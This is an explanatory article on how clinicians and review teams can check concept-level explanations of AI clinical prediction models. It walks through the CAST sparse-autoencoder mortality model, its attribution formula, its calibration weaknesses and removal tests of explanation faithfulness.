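# How clinicians check concept-level explanations of AI clinical prediction models before use

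## What a concept-level explanation shows and what the clinician is asked to check

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will have a particular outcome later (a prognostic model). Doctors used such models well before machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which gives guidance on reporting studies of prediction models, includes the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures among its examples. Clinicians use the estimates to decide whom to refer for more tests, whom to watch closely and when to start a treatment.

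The older prediction models are short, rule-based scores. They remain the most popular in practice, according to Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, because clinicians can work them out at the bedside and experts can inspect every term. Experts can't inspect a neural network this way. Collins and colleagues note that many machine learning methods yield no simple equation, and that sometimes even the predictors remain unclear. Concept-level explanations are meant to restore some of this transparency. Beside the predicted risk, the software lists the clinical concepts said to have driven it.

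Prediction models draw on structured records and free-text notes. Structured records hold laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and diagnosis codes in fixed fields. The kidney-injury model that Mincu, Loreaux and colleagues (2021) examined in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* takes 70,770 features, grouped hour by hour. Free-text notes hold history, reasoning and circumstances that no field captures, in the writer's own words. Feng and colleagues point out that "smoking" alone can mean that the patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to stop. Notes are also long. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EviGen*, predicted autism and ADHD from children's records that averaged more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per child, far more than a clinician could read to check one prediction.

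A clinical prediction model outputs a risk score, usually a probability between 0 and 1. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.18 for death within 30 days means that about 18 in every 100 patients with that score will die in that time. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Discrimination is how well the scores separate patients who have the outcome from those who do not. Both are measured over many patients, so a clinician can't use them to work out why a particular patient scored 0.18.

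### One patient, explained in words and in concepts

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman, is going home after nine days in hospital with pneumonia. Her discharge note records that her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rose from 0.9 to 2.6 on the third day and had fallen to 1.4 by discharge. It also mentions that her husband died last year under palliative care and that she walks to the bathroom without help. A model estimates her risk of death within 30 days at 0.18.

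A word-level explanation highlights the words that most affected the score. Here it might highlight "rose", "palliative", "husband" and "without", and the clinician has to guess what they mean together. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *CHiRPE* system predicts psychosis risk from interviews, object to the two standard displays because bar charts present words out of context and heatmaps run the length of the whole transcript. Neither resembles the summaries that clinicians reason with. Explanations of structured data have a similar problem, since they give a score for each laboratory value at each hour and leave the reader to combine them into a picture of the patient's illness.

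A concept-level explanation gives the account in clinical terms. Its usual form is an evidence trail, a ranked list of concepts, often with diagnosis codes, beside one patient's risk score. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, produce such trails with CAST, a system that predicts death after discharge from intensive care. For the invented patient a trail might look like this:

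| Concept | ICD-10-CM code | Attribution | Passage in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney failure | N17.9 | +0.41 | "creatinine rose from 0.9 to 2.6" |
| Palliative care | Z51.5 | +0.33 | "husband died last year under palliative care" |
| Independent walking | none | −0.24 | "walks to the bathroom without help" |
| Secondary malignancy | C79.9 | +0.12 | none shown |

The attribution is a signed number showing how much a concept raised or lowered this one prediction. Not every system supplies the last column. Mu and Chen describe the trail as the top-ranked concepts with their codes, while Li and colleagues link each factor to an exact quotation and the identifier of the note it came from.

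The codes come from ICD-10-CM, the US version of the World Health Organization's disease classification, which hospitals use mainly for billing and statistics. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the National Center for Health Statistics, set the rules. Under their *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), a code is based on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition, not on the clinical criteria behind that statement. A code in an evidence trail can instead come from a language model. In CAST, the model chooses a code for each concept, and that code then appears with the concept in every patient's list. N17.9 on the screen therefore does not mean that anyone diagnosed acute kidney failure in this woman.

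### Four ways of making the list

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts and then predicts from those estimates alone. The knee x-ray model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), for example, estimates concepts such as bone spurs and uses them to predict a severity grade. Training requires examples on which people have already marked the concepts, ten per x-ray in this case. Restricting the model to these concepts did not reduce its accuracy (the typical error was 0.418 grades when the two parts were trained together, against 0.441 for an ordinary network), and a radiologist can change a concept estimate and see how the grade changes. *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Kumar, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a related model that estimates six organ-failure scores, multiplies each by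 a relevance weight and adds up the results to get the risk of death. The weights, however, come from the network's full representation of the patient, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the six scores. Concept names can also mislead, since *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in concept bottleneck models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

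Other methods look for a concept inside a trained model without changing the model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this approach, mainly for images. An analyst defines a concept after training by collecting examples of it. Mincu and colleagues applied the approach to hospital records. To define acute kidney injury, they gathered stays in which normal kidney function deteriorated and stays in which it did not, recorded the network's internal activity in both groups, and fitted a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives a direction in the network's activity. Analysts measure whether the concept is present by how closely the network's activity for a patient lines up with that direction, and measure the concept's influence by how fast the predicted risk changes along it. The concept's meaning depends on the examples chosen. In this study, an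 "antibiotics" concept stood in for bacterial infection, though the two are not quite the same. Kumar and colleagues add that the method establishes a concept's contribution over many patients and not for each one, which makes it hard to use in an evidence trail.

A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of a concept. Neural networks represent a patient as a long row of numbers, and single numbers in the row typically mix unrelated clinical concepts, according to *Glyph* (2026), a system for interpreting models of clinical data. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the row as a few active features out of thousands. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on using the technique for discovery, this works because the new row may be longer than the old one, but only a few of its entries may differ from zero. Each entry in the new row is called a latent. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition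 of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath turned 384 numbers into 3,072 latents, with 16 active at a time.

For a model that reads notes, a person or a language model labels each latent with a concept after looking at its activating contexts, the passages in which it is most active. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, worked with measurements instead of text, so they gave a language model the typical values and time windows of the patients in whom each latent was strongest. A label can leave out some of what a latent responds to. Sainsbury and colleagues label one latent as elevated troponin with a high white cell count, though it also responds to electrolyte replacement. When they retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, only 21% of the latents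 recurred, and they advise treating individual latents as illustrative. Two autoencoders trained on the same prediction model could therefore give clinicians rather different sets of concepts for it.

Developers can also keep the word-level numbers and combine them by clinical topic, as Fong and colleagues do. Their interviews follow standard questions in a fixed order, grouped into 15 symptom domains such as ideas of guilt. The SHAP method scores each word by its average influence on the prediction, and the software averages the net scores within each domain and draws one bar per domain. The label "Ideas of guilt" on this chart shows which questions the person was answering, and is not evidence that the network has an internal feature for guilt. A language model first rewrites the answers as third-person summaries, so the scored words are not the person's own.

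### Two occasions for review

A hospital team deciding whether to approve a model may look at the same kind of list as a clinician deciding whether to accept one prediction, but they have very different ways of checking it.

The team reviewing a model before use has time, data on thousands of past patients and the power to reject the model. It can average attributions over a whole test set to see which concepts dominate. Mu and Chen call this a global behavioural audit and distinguish it from the trail for a single patient. They suggest that experts focus on the few hundred latents that affect predictions most. Reviewers can look for artifacts, which are patterns in documentation, such as a template heading, that predict the outcome without describing the patient's condition. Clinicians can also review the concepts while the model is being built, as they did in the project of Feng and colleagues,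 or the hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model works on live patient data without showing its output to the treating clinicians. Approval applies to a particular setting and isn't permanent. Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", and they ask for evaluation data that represent the people on whom the model will be used.

At the bedside, the clinician has a few minutes and the chart to decide whether to let the model's score influence one patient's care. The clinician also has information the model lacks, such as how the patient looked that morning or what her daughter said. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A convincing list of concepts could make overreliance more likely or less likely.

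The same error can appear on both occasions because every patient's explanation uses the same concept labels. If a mention of a husband's death produces the label "palliative care" in one patient's note, similar mentions may well do so in others. The clinician can spot and report a single case, but the team's data are needed to find out how common the error is.

### Four questions to ask of the list

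A concept can fail as a reason for a prediction in several ways, and the remedies differ. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Is the cited evidence in the record?
2. Do the label and code describe it correctly?
3. Did the model's score depend on it?
4. Is it a good clinical reason for this prediction?

**Evidence in the record.** Clinicians can check the chart to see whether a listed concept applies to the patient, and a quoted passage makes this quick. Li and colleagues use software to search the cited note for each quoted passage and flag any that do not match, so the clinician need not reread the file. *MedicalBench* (2026) tests whether language models can decide if a note supports a candidate concept and point to the supporting text. In the invented trail, "secondary malignancy" comes with no passage. A clinician who finds no cancer in the woman's history can discount it, but in a long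 record it is hard to know when to stop looking. Checking the listed concepts also reveals little about what the list omits. If the woman has severe heart failure and the trail omits it, the clinician can notice the omission but still not know whether the model gave heart failure no weight or the display cut the list short.

**Label and code.** The note contains the words "palliative care," but they refer to someone other than the patient. Any reader of the passage would see this, but a clinician who isn't shown it sees only a reasonable-looking concept with an official code. Checking the code takes a little more knowledge, because clinicians and coders apply different tests. For acute kidney injury, a clinician would compare the creatinine values with the diagnostic criteria, while a coder following CMS and NCHS rules would look for a provider's statement that the patient has the condition.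 The woman could therefore meet the clinical criteria without having a documented diagnosis to code. A clinician can't tell from one chart whether a label suits its latent across all patients. That takes an audit of many activating contexts, preferably by people who did not write the labels.

**Dependence of the score.** Clinical experience is of little use in judging whether the score depended on a concept. Kidney failure is in the note and the label is fair, but the model may still have produced 0.18 for other reasons. Mincu and colleagues note that, with their own method, a concept can be present in a patient's data without the model relying on it for the prediction. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model used, and plausible when it looks reasonable to a clinician. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against conflating the two and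 suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) links such explanations to overreliance. It also found that faithfulness and plausibility tended to rise together across language models, but the sample was small and another language model graded plausibility. Even if that tendency holds across models, it does not show that a particular row in one patient's trail is faithful.

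Someone with access to the model has to test whether the score depends on a concept, for instance by removing the concept from the model's internal activity and recomputing the score. The attribution on the screen reports the result of some such calculation, which the clinician cannot check there. A concept bottleneck model is a partial exception, since a user can edit a concept and see the prediction change. Koh and colleagues note that this shows how the model would respond to a different concept value, not what would happen if the patient were different. Terms also vary in this literature. Li and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean support in the patient's record, and Kumar and colleagues define explainability by whether experts find an explanation understandable, useful and plausible. A high rating on either measure does not establish that the score depended on the listed concept.

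Clinicians have the expertise to judge whether there is **a good clinical reason** for a concept to count toward a prediction. The woman's creatinine had largely recovered by discharge, so a doctor may decide that a kidney injury on the third day has little bearing on her next month. The concept need not cause the outcome. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may be closely associated with arthritis and help predict it without causing it. But deciding how strongly a finding should count requires outcome data, which neither the screen nor the chart contains, and a concept can make perfect medical sense and still be worthless. For example, records from the end of a hospital stay contain comfort-care orders and withdrawals of treatment, which reveal that the patient is dying. When Sainsbury and colleagues used whole stays as input, their latents separated intensive-care patients who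 died from those who survived with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the first 48 hours, the score was 0.871. A clinician who saw "comfort care" at the top of a list for predicted death would find it reasonable. Someone has to check the times in the development data to discover that the model learned from entries made too late to be useful.

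## How a risk score is broken down into concepts and codes

CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning) produces the kind of evidence trail shown for the invented patient. It predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of going home. Mu and Chen published it in August 2026, with enough detail to follow each step from the discharge note to the ranked list.

The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. There are 49,832 notes on 39,705 patients, excluding patients who died in hospital or went to hospice. Deaths outside hospital come from state death certificates. About 1,830 of the notes, or 3.7%, belong to patients who died within the 30 days. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained other models on the same data, reports a split of 34,759 notes for training, 7,505 for tuning and 7,568 for testing.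 The test set therefore contains only about 270 deaths.

### From words to latents

CAST starts with an encoder, a network already trained on clinical text to represent words in context. Mu and Chen tried ClinicalBERT, which takes up to 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which takes up to 4,096. Discharge notes run to about 5,000 tokens, so the software cuts each one into overlapping chunks. The encoder's layers turn each token into a row of numbers and repeatedly revise it to reflect the context, so "failure" gets a different row after "kidney" than after "treatment".

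A sparse autoencoder then takes the rows from one layer (Mu and Chen used layer 8 or layer 11 in their main experiments) and rewrites each as activations of 8,192 latents. The simplest version, TopK, keeps the 64 largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Every latent also has a decoder direction, a fixed row of numbers that represents its contribution to the original row. The autoencoder multiplies each of the 64 activations by its latent's direction and adds the results to produce an approximate copy of the original row. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the copy as close as possible. A second version, Matryoshka, nests smaller sets of 512 and 2,048 latents inside the full set, which encourages the smaller sets to represent broad patterns.

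Mu and Chen trained the autoencoders on 200,000 notes, about 410 million tokens, and then froze them. The training did not use data on which patients died. The latents are patterns that help reconstruct the encoder's representation of clinical text, and they include line breaks as well as medical patterns.

### Names and codes

To label a latent, the software sends the ten contexts that activate the latent most strongly to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from Google. It prompts Gemini for a one- or two-sentence description, a judgement on whether the concept is related to mortality, and five formal medical terms. Gemini also puts each latent into one of seven categories, which include clinical concepts, formatting artifacts and traces left by removing patients' names.

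The software looks up the five terms in a database of ICD-10-CM codes, and Gemini may choose only from the codes that the search returns, so it cannot invent one. It can still choose a code that fits badly, because the search depends on Gemini's own reading of the ten passages. The prompt makes a bad fit more likely when a latent responds to formatting, because it requires Gemini to take search terms from whatever medical context is visible nearby. A latent for line breaks in a drug list could therefore lead to codes about the drugs' uses.

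Between 48% and 58% of the latents received at least one code, depending on the encoder, layer and type of autoencoder. Many of the rest may have no good equivalent code. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* found that the features learned by a network trained on MIMIC-IV event records formed a clinical vocabulary distinct from the ICD's. Gemini also labeled 71% to 80% of CAST's latents mortality-related. It probably applied this label generously, since the share is high for a dictionary built to reconstruct general clinical text and its prompt specified that the network predicts death within 30 days.

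### Subtracting the artifacts

Mu and Chen used most of the labels only to explain predictions, but they used the artifact labels to change the model. A model that relies on one hospital's documentation habits may fail at another, so they removed latents that Gemini labelled as artifacts. Because the labels vary between runs, they ran the labelling three times and removed a latent only if Gemini labelled it all three times as a formatting or de-identification artifact unrelated to mortality.

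Removal is a subtraction. At each token, the software multiplies the activation of every artifact latent by its decoder direction and takes the result away from the encoder's row:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in \text{artifacts}} z_{t,j}\, W_{\text{dec}}[j,:]$$

Here $h_t$ is the original row for token $t$, $\tilde{h}_t$ is the corrected row, $z_{t,j}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at that token, and $W_{\text{dec}}[j,:]$ is the latent's decoder direction. The layers below this point stay fixed, and the layers above it train on the corrected rows. A final step combines the chunks of the note into a single risk of death. In one published case, the model confidently predicted death for a patient who survived. With the subtraction, it correctly predicted survival, and the clinical latents stayed active.

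A simpler design would predict death from the latents alone, so that every input to the prediction could appear on the list. Mu and Chen tested a version of this by training a light classifier on summed latent activations. It separated deaths from survivals less well than ordinary fine-tuning, in which the upper layers train on the uncorrected rows. Its AUROC was between 0.771 and 0.827, compared with 0.825 to 0.867 for fine-tuning. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sainsbury and colleagues saw the same pattern in structured records from MIMIC-IV, where the latents scored 0.836 and the original numbers 0.914 once the researchers had excluded late entries that reveal the outcome.

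CAST avoids this loss by keeping everything in the row except the subtracted artifacts, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The unreconstructed part can therefore influence the score without ever appearing in the evidence trail. Any artifacts in that part also remain, as do any that were identified in only two of the three labelling runs.

### The number beside each concept

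CAST calculates the attribution after training, separately for each patient. For latent $j$ and note $x$ it is

$$A_j(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j}(x)\,\langle \nabla_t s(x),\, W_{\text{dec}}[j,:]\rangle$$

- $s(x)$ is the model's score for death before conversion to a probability. It is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has a logit of 0 and a risk of 10% has a logit of about −2.2.
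- $t$ counts through the $T$ tokens of the note.
- $z_{t,j}(x)$ is how active the latent is at token $t$. It is zero at most tokens.
- $\nabla_t s(x)$ is the gradient, a row of numbers showing how fast the logit changes as each number in the token's corrected row changes.
- $W_{\text{dec}}[j,:]$ is the latent's decoder direction, as before.
- The angle brackets multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the approximate rise in the logit for each unit of the latent's activity at that token.

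Suppose a latent for kidney failure is active at two tokens in a note. At "creatinine" its activation is 2.0 and the product in brackets is 0.05. At "renal" they are 1.0 and 0.02. The attribution is 2.0 × 0.05 + 1.0 × 0.02 = 0.12. If the risk without this concept is 10%, adding it raises the logit from −2.20 to −2.08 and the risk to about 11.1%.

The same 0.12 would raise a risk of 50% to 53%, but a risk of 1% to only about 1.13%. Clinicians who read attributions as percentage points will misread them. In the trail for the 74-year-old woman, "palliative care" had an attribution of +0.33 and her risk was 18%. Removing that concept would lower her risk to about 13.6%, so the model has added more than four percentage points because of her husband's care. The clinician can see this in the display only if the software converts the attribution to percentage points.

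The formula estimates how much deleting each latent's contribution would change the logit. An exact calculation would delete one contribution, rerun the upper layers, and record the change, for each of thousands of latents. The gradient gives estimates for all of them in one forward and one backward pass, and Mu and Chen processed the whole test set in about six minutes on a single graphics processor. In the 30 notes they checked, the estimates ranked concepts almost exactly as actual deletion did.

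The attributions in the finished trail don't add up to the patient's logit, because each one measures how much a separate deletion changes the score, and the score also depends on everything outside the dictionary.

### Does it predict better?

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoders. The table lists the fine-tuning result first, then the CAST result. PR-AUC summarises, over all possible cut-offs, what share of flagged patients die and what share of deaths the model flags. Guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.036 here. F1 combines the same two quantities at a single cut-off, here the one that worked best on the tuning data. Higher is better for the first three measures, and lower is better for the Brier score.

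| Encoder, layer and autoencoder | AUROC | PR-AUC | F1, tuned cut-off | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11, TopK | 0.832 → 0.858 | 0.231 → 0.246 | 0.294 → 0.300 | 0.091 → 0.088 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11, Matryoshka | 0.832 → 0.838 | 0.231 → 0.246 | 0.294 → 0.293 | 0.091 → 0.069 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8, TopK | 0.825 → 0.843 | 0.209 → 0.236 | 0.261 → 0.270 | 0.082 → 0.084 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8, Matryoshka | 0.825 → 0.842 | 0.209 → 0.236 | 0.261 → 0.292 | 0.082 → 0.051 |
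| Longformer, 11, TopK | 0.867 → 0.874 | 0.265 → 0.270 | 0.329 → 0.341 | 0.191 → 0.122 |
| Longformer, 11, Matryoshka | 0.867 → 0.864 | 0.265 → 0.251 | 0.329 → 0.276 | 0.191 → 0.160 |
| Longformer, 8, TopK | 0.856 → 0.852 | 0.243 → 0.236 | 0.279 → 0.309 | 0.151 → 0.090 |
| Longformer, 8, Matryoshka | 0.856 → 0.853 | 0.243 → 0.252 | 0.279 → 0.307 | 0.151 → 0.082 |

Mu and Chen tested the differences with 10,000 resamples of the test set. AUROC improved significantly in four of the eight comparisons. PR-AUC and F1 at the tuned cut-off did not improve significantly in any. The Brier score improved in seven and got worse in the eighth, ClinicalBERT at layer 8 with TopK. With Longformer at layer 11, the Matryoshka version was worse than fine-tuning on AUROC, PR-AUC and tuned F1.

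The paper's larger gains are in F1 at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which rose significantly in five comparisons. Much of this gain comes from the choice of cut-off. For Longformer at layer 11, F1 at the fixed cut-off was 0.176 with fine-tuning and 0.279 with the TopK version of CAST. Tuning the cut-off for each method shrank the gap from 0.10 to about 0.01. CAST had mostly shifted the scores to a range where 0.5 worked better as a cut-off.

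F1 is also a poor guide to clinical value at any cut-off. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) gives a cancer-detection example in which missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. A test with higher specificity had the best F1. The most sensitive test, which a clinician would prefer, had the best net benefit, a measure that weighs the harm of false alarms against the benefit of finding cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of the paper's criteria for a sound measure.

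Much simpler models rank patients about as well as CAST. On the same benchmark, Yoon and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.858 for a plain convolutional network trained from scratch and 0.859 for a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters. CAST's range in the table is 0.838 to 0.874. Deleting the visible artifacts from the notes before training also did nearly as well as CAST in one setting, with an AUROC of 0.855 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, but helped less consistently elsewhere. CAST's main advantage is therefore the evidence trail, which it provides with little or no loss in ranking performance. The small differences in AUROC are uncertain because Mu and Chen trained each model once, from one random seed. Their resampling accounts for chance in the choice of test patients but not in training.

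### A sensible list beside a badly calibrated score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0. A score of 0.05 sounds good until one compares it with what a model would get by knowing nothing about individual patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe such a null model, which gives everyone the average risk. If a proportion $p$ of patients die, the null model's squared error is $(1-p)^2$ for each death and $p^2$ for each survival, so its Brier score is

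$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

About 3.6% of the test patients died, so a null model that predicts a 3.6% risk for every patient would have a Brier score of about 0.035 (0.036 × 0.964), where lower is better. CAST's eight Brier scores in the table are all worse, ranging from 0.051 to 0.160. On the scaled Brier score, where 0 is the null model and 1 is perfect, CAST scores between about −0.5 and −3.6.

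Unlike the null model, CAST can tell patients apart, but its predicted risks are too high. Even if it gave every patient who died a risk of zero, those deaths would add at most 0.036 to its Brier score. The rest of the score must come from overestimated risks for survivors. The root-mean-square predicted risk among survivors must have been at least 36% in the worst configuration and at least 12% in the best. Mu and Chen are right that CAST improves calibration, but only compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which was even more poorly calibrated in most settings.

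A likely cause of the error is that Mu and Chen made each death count about 26 times as much as each survival during training. They did this to discourage the model from predicting survival for everyone, which would be right 96% of the time. With this weighting alone, a model that fit the weighted data perfectly would give a patient of average risk a score of 50%. Mu and Chen also used a focal loss, which reduces the influence of easy cases, so their scores may not match this figure exactly. All the encoder models used the same weighting, so the results don't show how much of the error it caused.

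Research on a related technique supports this. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical models on ten datasets after balancing the numbers of patients with and without the outcome. AUROC hardly changed, but the Brier score usually got worse. For death within 48 hours in intensive care, which occurred in 4.6% of cases, the Brier score rose from 0.034 to 0.155 when they discarded survivors to equalize the groups. When they instead duplicated the records of patients who died, which is closer to what Mu and Chen's weights do, it rose only to 0.037. In data on undiagnosed diabetes, however, duplicating the rare cases raised one model's score from 0.027 to 0.162. The damage from weighting is therefore hard to predict, so a hospital has to measure it.

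Clinicians could check every row of the evidence trail without detecting that the software had added 2 to every patient's logit. A patient with a risk of 3.6% would appear to have a risk of about 22%, but the concepts, codes, attributions and order would all stay the same. Each attribution is the difference between the logits with and without a concept, so the added 2 cancels out.

The usual repair is recalibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe a method that fits a simple equation relating the model's logits to observed outcomes, then replaces each logit with a corrected one. If the fitted slope is positive, this keeps patients in the same order. It would also multiply all the attributions by the same number, so their ranking would not change. Recalibration needs outcome data, ideally from the hospital that will use the model. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning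 Based Prediction Models* (2025), a simulation study, found that recalibration did not always correct the overestimated risks. Mu and Chen report no recalibrated results. Overestimation matters whenever a decision depends on a cut-off. If a palliative care team saw every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, inflated scores could fill its list with patients whose actual risk was low.

### What Mu and Chen leave to be done

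Mu and Chen call CAST a research-stage framework, not a deployable clinical model. It is mainly meant to make predictions hold up in new settings, but they have not yet tested it at another hospital. They applied the trained models to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, an older database. For each encoder and layer, the best CAST version beat fine-tuning on F1 at the 0.5 cut-off, and a CAST version also had the best Brier score. But MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital, and 120,000 of the notes used to train the autoencoders came from MIMIC-III. Mu and Chen decline to call this a test of distribution shift, and they ask for evaluation on other kinds of notes and on outcomes other than death.

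No clinician has annotated the latents to check Gemini's labels. The three labelling runs show how often Gemini gives the same label, and an error repeated in every run would pass the unanimity rule. Mu and Chen also want experts to review the list of subtracted latents, since a feature of the documentation can carry medical information. One subtracted latent responds to ticked boxes such as "(x) yes". In the published example, the box records whether services had been considered, and a doctor might well want the model to use that information.

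Documentation habits can also vary with the kinds of patients a ward treats. Subtracting the effect of these habits could make predictions better for one group and worse for another. This would not show up in average results, so Mu and Chen call for separate tests in patient subgroups. They leave the choice of a clinically useful cut-off to prospective evaluation, in which researchers apply the model to new patients and wait for the outcomes. They say clinicians also need to assess the evidence trail.

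## Tests on the model: did it use the concepts it lists?

A removal test is the basic way to check whether a risk score depended on a listed concept. A developer deletes the concept's contribution inside the model and recomputes the score. A large change shows that the score depended on the concept. A small change is harder to interpret, because two latents can carry much the same information. For example, CAST's most influential concepts include "gait/mobility status" and "independent ambulation". If a developer deletes one, the model may still get most of the information from the other.

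### Checking CAST's numbers against real deletions

Mu and Chen checked CAST's estimated attributions by deleting latents and measuring the effect. They picked 30 test notes at random from those with a predicted risk between 5% and 95%. In each note, they took the 100 most active latents and the 100 with the largest attributions, about 180 in total because the two groups overlapped. They deleted these latents one at a time and compared each change in the logit with that latent's estimated attribution.

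The average rank correlation was 0.976, where 1 means that the estimates and the deletions give the concepts the same ranking. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, was 0.935. The average error was 38% of the size of the true effect.

So the order is good, but a correlation of 0.976 leaves more room for shuffling than it seems to. Rank correlation is

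$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts and $d$ is the number of places by which the estimate misplaces each one. With 180 concepts, 0.976 corresponds to a typical displacement of about 11 places. Most of the shuffling probably happens among concepts with effects near zero, where a tiny error changes the rank. Mu and Chen give no separate figure for the top of the list, which is the part a clinician sees.

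The estimated effect sizes are less accurate than their order. The "palliative care" row in the invented woman's trail shows +0.33. An error of 38% in either direction would put the true effect between about 0.20 and 0.46, so deleting the concept would lower her risk from 18% to somewhere between 15% and 12%. "Acute kidney failure", at +0.41, might not belong above it. Two decimal places on the screen suggest more precision than the method has. Developers could fix this by running exact deletions for the few rows on display, which would take only one rerun of the upper layers per row.

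### Removing groups of concepts, with and without good controls

Mu and Chen also blocked groups of latents at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT. They blocked latents that Gemini had labelled as mortality-related and, separately, an equal number it had labelled as artifacts. Blocking the mortality-related latents made PR-AUC and F1 worse, and blocking the artifacts improved both. As groups, then, Gemini's labels separate latents that help the prediction from latents that don't, but many individual labels in the mortality-related group could still be wrong.

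Deleting the same number of latents from each set also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Deleting a latent that is active in every note disturbs the model more than deleting one that is rarely active, whatever either of them means. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of general language models, uses a stricter control in which each comparison set has the same number of latents, active about as often and as strongly as the targeted ones. Deleting the targeted latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and model, and by more than deleting the comparison latents did.

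Sainsbury and colleagues ran a controlled test on a clinical model, but the result was much less clear. Their model, FlatASCEND, reads a patient's record as a sequence of coded events and generates likely future events. INR measures how slowly blood clots, so it is higher in patients on the blood thinner warfarin. The model's simulated futures showed the same pattern. The researchers looked for features that responded to high INR results and deleted or weakened them. If the model used these features to represent warfarin's effect, the effect should have shrunk. For comparison, they did the same to 10 to 20 random sets of features in each experiment.

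| Intervention | Change in warfarin's effect, INR features | Average change, random sets | Range, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, activity replaced by autoencoder's copy | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, only the features subtracted | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, only the features subtracted | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, stronger attenuation | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

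The INR features did not produce a change clearly outside the random range in any experiment, so none of the results was formally significant. The original effect was only +0.052, and in the last experiment the random sets shifted it by about that much on average. Without the random sets, −0.140 would have looked like a striking success. The study did improve the method by reducing noise. Replacing the network's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy adds noise at every position. CAST instead subtracts only the chosen features, which cut this noise about 86-fold.

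Some software ranks concepts by how active they are, which avoids deletion but doesn't measure how much each concept affects the score. The effect of removing a concept depends on its activity multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that the average effect therefore includes a covariance term, positive or negative, that average activity misses. For example, a concept may be most active in the patients for whom the model is least sensitive to it. A list ranked by activity shows which concepts the network detected, but it could look just like a list of the concepts that changed the score.

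Yeo and colleagues tested their ranking of concepts by importance. Their software selects 64 concepts for each intensive-care patient, and they deleted these either in order of importance or in random order. After 26 deletions, the predicted risk of death had changed by an average of 17.0 percentage points with the ranked order and 9.9 with the random order. The ranking is clearly informative. But since deleting 26 of the 64 concepts at random changed the risk by almost ten points, the influence must be spread over many concepts, and a display of the top five would omit much of it. Some of the change also comes from the autoencoder, because the prediction after deletion uses its reconstruction of the patient's data.

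The result of a removal test can also depend on what replaces the removed data. Yeo and colleagues compared their explanation method with older ones on five prediction models by removing the measurements each method ranked highest and seeing how far the prediction moved. Their method came first on four models when they replaced each measurement with the same patient's nearest other value, on two when they deleted the measurements, and on one when they substituted the typical value from the training data. They prefer the nearest value because it keeps the record realistic. That is a sensible reason, but a claim that one explanation method is the most faithful means little unless the replacement rule is reported with it.

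### What the list leaves out

A removal test on listed concepts can't detect an influence that has no row in the list. For each token, CAST's classifier receives the sum of three parts:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \sum_{j \in \text{kept}} z_{t,j}\,W_{\text{dec}}[j,:] + b + r_t$$

The first part comes from the latents that remain after the artifact subtraction. The second, $b$, is the same for every token. The third, $r_t$, is the residual, or what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The attributions cover only the first part.

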